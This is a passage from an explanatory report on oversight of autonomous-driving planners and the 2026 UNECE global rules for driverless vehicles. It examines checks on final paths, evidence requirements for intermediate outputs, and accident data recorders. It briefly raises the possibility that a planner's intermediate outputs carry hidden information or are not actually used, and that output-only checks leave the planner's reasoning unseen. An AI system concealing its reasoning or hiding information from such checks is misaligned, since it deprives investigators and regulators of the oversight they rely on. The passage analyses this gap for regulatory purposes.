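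A rule-based check on the final path is a compromise that limits the result but lets the planner use whatever information helps. The drop in score on navtest shows that such a check can hurt performance when it relies on faulty facts. Checking only the path also defeats much of the purpose of process supervision, because the planner's reasons remain hidden.

### Do driving rules require evidence about intermediate outputs?

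On 24 June 2026, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a framework based on a safety case and a safety management system. Manufacturers must show that their automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

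UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed global regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world testing, a documented safety case, and monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service. It mentions no requirement to show that intermediate outputs are accurate, that the planner uses them or that they contain no hidden information.

This fits the rules' general approach. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria, according to session reports on the page for UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

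A manufacturer could therefore include intervention tests or checks on intermediate outputs in its safety case, or rely instead on evidence about the behaviour of the whole car. The UNECE summary gives modular systems no advantage over end-to-end ones.

Some requirements deal more directly with the system's internals. A June amendment proposed by UNECE would have manufacturers describe how an automated driving feature responds to failures, including through redundancy or diverse systems. A manufacturer might therefore document a separate validation layer, but the amendment wouldn't require the planner to use readable outputs.

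The rules also require a data recorder. An amendment that UNECE published in May proposed requiring images from 7 seconds before a recorded event to 7 seconds after it. In the invented accident, those images would show the pedestrian stepping off the kerb and let an investigator confirm that the box was correct. To find out why the car did not brake, the investigator would also need the sensor data, the exact software version and preferably the planner's internal vectors. The UNECE summaries don't mention any duty to keep the vectors.
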